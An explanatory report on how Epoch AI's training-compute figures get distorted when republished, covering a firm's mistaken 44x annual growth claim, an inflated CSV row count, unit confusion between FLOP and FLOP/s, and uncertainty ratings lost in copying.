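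The same pair of numbers appears in DataHub's *Epoch Data on AI Models*, in a caption written for a copy of Epoch AI's data, so a lost decimal point is probably not the explanation. According to the caption, the typical notable model used about 3.8 times more compute each year from 2010 to 2022, and the median model's compute then grew about 44-fold "from 2023 to 2024 alone". If the firm or one of its sources started from that caption, a change between two years became an annual rate for 2023 to 2026, and notable models became frontier models.

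Even the 44-fold jump in the median is weak evidence of growth in compute, because the median depends on which models are listed. Epoch AI's list lacks very small models from 2024, and leaving them out raises the median even if no one trained a larger model. DataHub's chart doesn't match the caption either. Someone entered the end points of its trend lines by hand. The line after 2022 rises about 26-fold a year, and the line labelled 3.8 times a year rises only 2.5-fold.

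A quick calculation would have exposed the error. If training compute had grown 44-fold a year, the largest run would have reached around 2 × 10^30 FLOP three years after GPT-4, an increase of about 85,000-fold. That is more than 3,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, running at 40% of their peak speed, would have needed about seven years to complete such a run.

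Tech Jacks Solutions presented the 44x growth rate with more certainty each time it used the figure. *The 44x Problem* (2026) warned investors and compliance teams that their plans assumed much slower growth. A few days later, *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) described the rate as "confirmed", partly because several of the firm's earlier articles contained it. The firm labelled the evidence "Qualified Weak" on all three pages, but put 44x in all three summaries and two of the headlines.

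### From 12 models to 30 in 12 days

The same articles reported that the number of models above the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold had risen from 12 on 20 April 2026 to more than 30 on 2 May. The firm suggested that a burst of new releases or a change in Epoch AI's methods could explain the rise, and wrote that new models might now be crossing the threshold every week.

Epoch AI had already counted over 30 such models by June 2025, ten months before the supposed jump. It had seen about two new ones a month during 2024, and at that rate 18 would have taken about nine months rather than 12 days.

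Tech Jacks Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* (2026) attributed its count of 12 notable models to an Epoch AI "Frontier Compute Report". The count may come from a filtered version of the database, such as one that excludes models without a compute figure. Whatever the count's origin, the firm compared it with a broader one and treated the difference as growth.

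The mistake could have had practical effects, because the firm wrote for compliance teams and told them their April figures were out of date. It also wrote that the 12 models definitely triggered the Act's presumption of systemic risk. Whether a model near the threshold is above it depends on its developer's records, which Epoch AI can't see.

### A file with 21,000 models

DataHub says its copy of Epoch AI's full database, dated 19 March 2026, has about 21,600 rows. Epoch AI's own page, which Longterm Wiki saved the next day, listed over 3,200 models. By the summer, Epoch AI's figure was over 3,500, about a sixth of DataHub's row count.

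The likely cause is the way CSV files store text. Each record normally takes up one line, but a text field inside quotation marks can contain line breaks. Software that reads the file properly treats the whole field as one cell, but a program that only counts lines includes every line of every abstract and note.

Malik (2026), a student at the University of Calgary, loaded Epoch AI's four files for a data-cleaning assignment in *CPSC 573 Final Project* and found 5,538 cells with line breaks in the largest file.

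| File | DataHub's rows | Models in Malik's copy | Rows per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | About 21,600 | 3,237 | 6.7 |
| Notable | About 7,400 | 981 | 7.5 |
| Large-scale | About 3,600 | 491 | 7.3 |
| Frontier | About 1,600 | 137 | 11.7 |

If the figure of 21,600 counts lines rather than models, the full file would need about 18,400 extra lines. That is 3.3 line breaks for each affected cell, which is reasonable for abstracts and notes. The file size also supports this explanation. DataHub's copy is 5.72 megabytes, or only about 265 characters for each of 21,600 models, and most models have an abstract, which is usually longer than that by itself. With 3,237 models, the average is about 1,800 characters. Nobody has published a direct count of the lines, but the explanation fits this evidence.

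DataHub also offers the files to scripts and AI agents at permanent addresses that it calls "safe to hardcode". Software will get the right number of models if it reads the files properly, but not if it relies on the description.

Malik also found problems when combining the files. The full list should include every model in the smaller ones, but 83 models had no match by name. Malik added them and finished with 3,305 models, more than Epoch AI had published, though some of the 83 may be the same models under slightly different names. The full list also had 15 repeated entries, although model names are supposed to be unique.

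### Errors that leave the number intact

A copied number can be exactly right and still mislead, if the unit or the description changes.

*When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024), an Associated Press story published by KSL, gives the American threshold as a speed of 10^26 operations per second, or "100 septillion calculations each second". The executive order sets the threshold as a total for the whole training run. Reaching that speed would take about 100 billion H100 chips, roughly 5,000 times the world's stock at the end of 2025. Heim recommends writing FLOP for the total and FLOP/s for the speed, because the common plural "FLOPs" can be read as either.

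Human Progress' *Training computation of notable AI has doubled every six months* reposts an Our World in Data passage stating that Gemini 1.0 Ultra used 100 million times more compute than AlexNet. The ratio matches Epoch AI's current figures, but the passage presents it as fact, although Google never published Gemini's training compute and Epoch AI labels its estimate Low-precision. The uncertainty matters little here, since a tenfold overestimate would still leave a 10-million-fold increase. It would matter a great deal in ranking Gemini against GPT-4o, whose estimate is only 24% lower.

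**Model counts get treated as a measure of national capability.** Poleg avoids this mistake in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*. He adds up the training compute of notable models in each year and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it, but he warns that his chart describes the selected database and does not measure all national investment or capability. This matters because a few very large estimates dominate such a sum. For 2025, xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 together come to nearly 10^27 FLOP, about 27 times the largest known Chinese run, so the American share that year depends heavily on two estimates for one company.

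Simple counts can also be wrong, because Epoch AI's country field can repeat a country's name when a model has authors from several institutions there. In Malik's copy, 1,041 models had "United States of America" once, 199 had it twice and 55 had it three times. An exact-match search would miss 254 American models, and 107 Chinese ones for the same reason. The ratio between the two countries would hardly change, but the totals would be about a fifth too low.

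**Counts of database entries get read as counts of models released.** Malik read the number of models per year as exponential growth in publication. In the same table, the number falls from 946 in 2024 to 538 in 2025. It fell because Epoch AI's staff had had less time to add the newest models; developers almost certainly didn't release 43% fewer. The staff's choice of which older models to add also shaped the earlier increase.

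**Training compute is reported as capability.** DataHub describes the frontier file as "the most capable models at each point in time", and Malik describes it similarly, but Epoch AI selects those models by training compute alone. Malik's comparison of the files shows the difference, since 14 of the 137 frontier models did not appear in the notable file, although record performance is enough to make a model notable. Compute and capability are associated, as Heim argues in his defence of thresholds, but he treats compute as a trigger for closer examination of a model. Sara Hooker, who then led research at the AI company Cohere's nonprofit laboratory, wrote in a July 2024 paper that there was "no clear scientific support" for using compute to measure risk, according to KSL.

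**Outdated forecasts can stay in circulation.** The EA Crux Project page still gives Epoch AI's 2022 forecast that good-quality text would run out in the mid-2020s. Epoch AI moved the date to about 2028 in its 2024 version, but the page doesn't mention the change and lists "high-quality text exhaustion begins" as an expected development for 2025 and 2026.

### What survives copying

Where Epoch AI puts a warning largely determines whether it reaches the reader. The ratings and notes are columns in the data files, so anyone who copies a whole file copies them too, but a separate documentation page explains what the ratings mean. The small question mark that warns readers about Speculative models appears only on Epoch AI's own charts, so it is lost when someone redraws them.

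| Copy | Sign of uncertainty | Which models it covers | Date of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our World in Data, April 2026 | "Some uncertainty" | Notable, in the title | 7 March 2026 |
| Our World in Data, December 2026 | Ratings with ranges; reported or estimated | Notable, with criteria | 26 November 2026 |
| DataHub | Ratings without ranges | Named, but frontier misdescribed | 19 March 2026 |
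| *Data Dictionary* | High, medium or low | Notable, with several frontier rules | 2 May 2026 |
| BOND | None beside the headline count | Above 10^23 FLOP | April 2025 |
| Human Progress | None beside the Gemini figure | "Notable", undefined | Not given |

Almost everyone who reuses the figures credits Epoch AI, because the licence requires it, but the credit alone doesn't show that a figure is accurate. Tech Jacks Solutions credited Epoch AI for the 44x figure. A link to the exact page, with the date of download, would have let a reader find the error in a few minutes.

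Epoch AI's files could include more information about uncertainty. They have columns for the lowest and highest plausible training compute, which a republisher could plot as error bars. In Malik's copy, only 26 of the 3,237 models had a lower bound and 41 had an upper one. For nearly all the others, a chart maker has to look up what the rating means and calculate the range.
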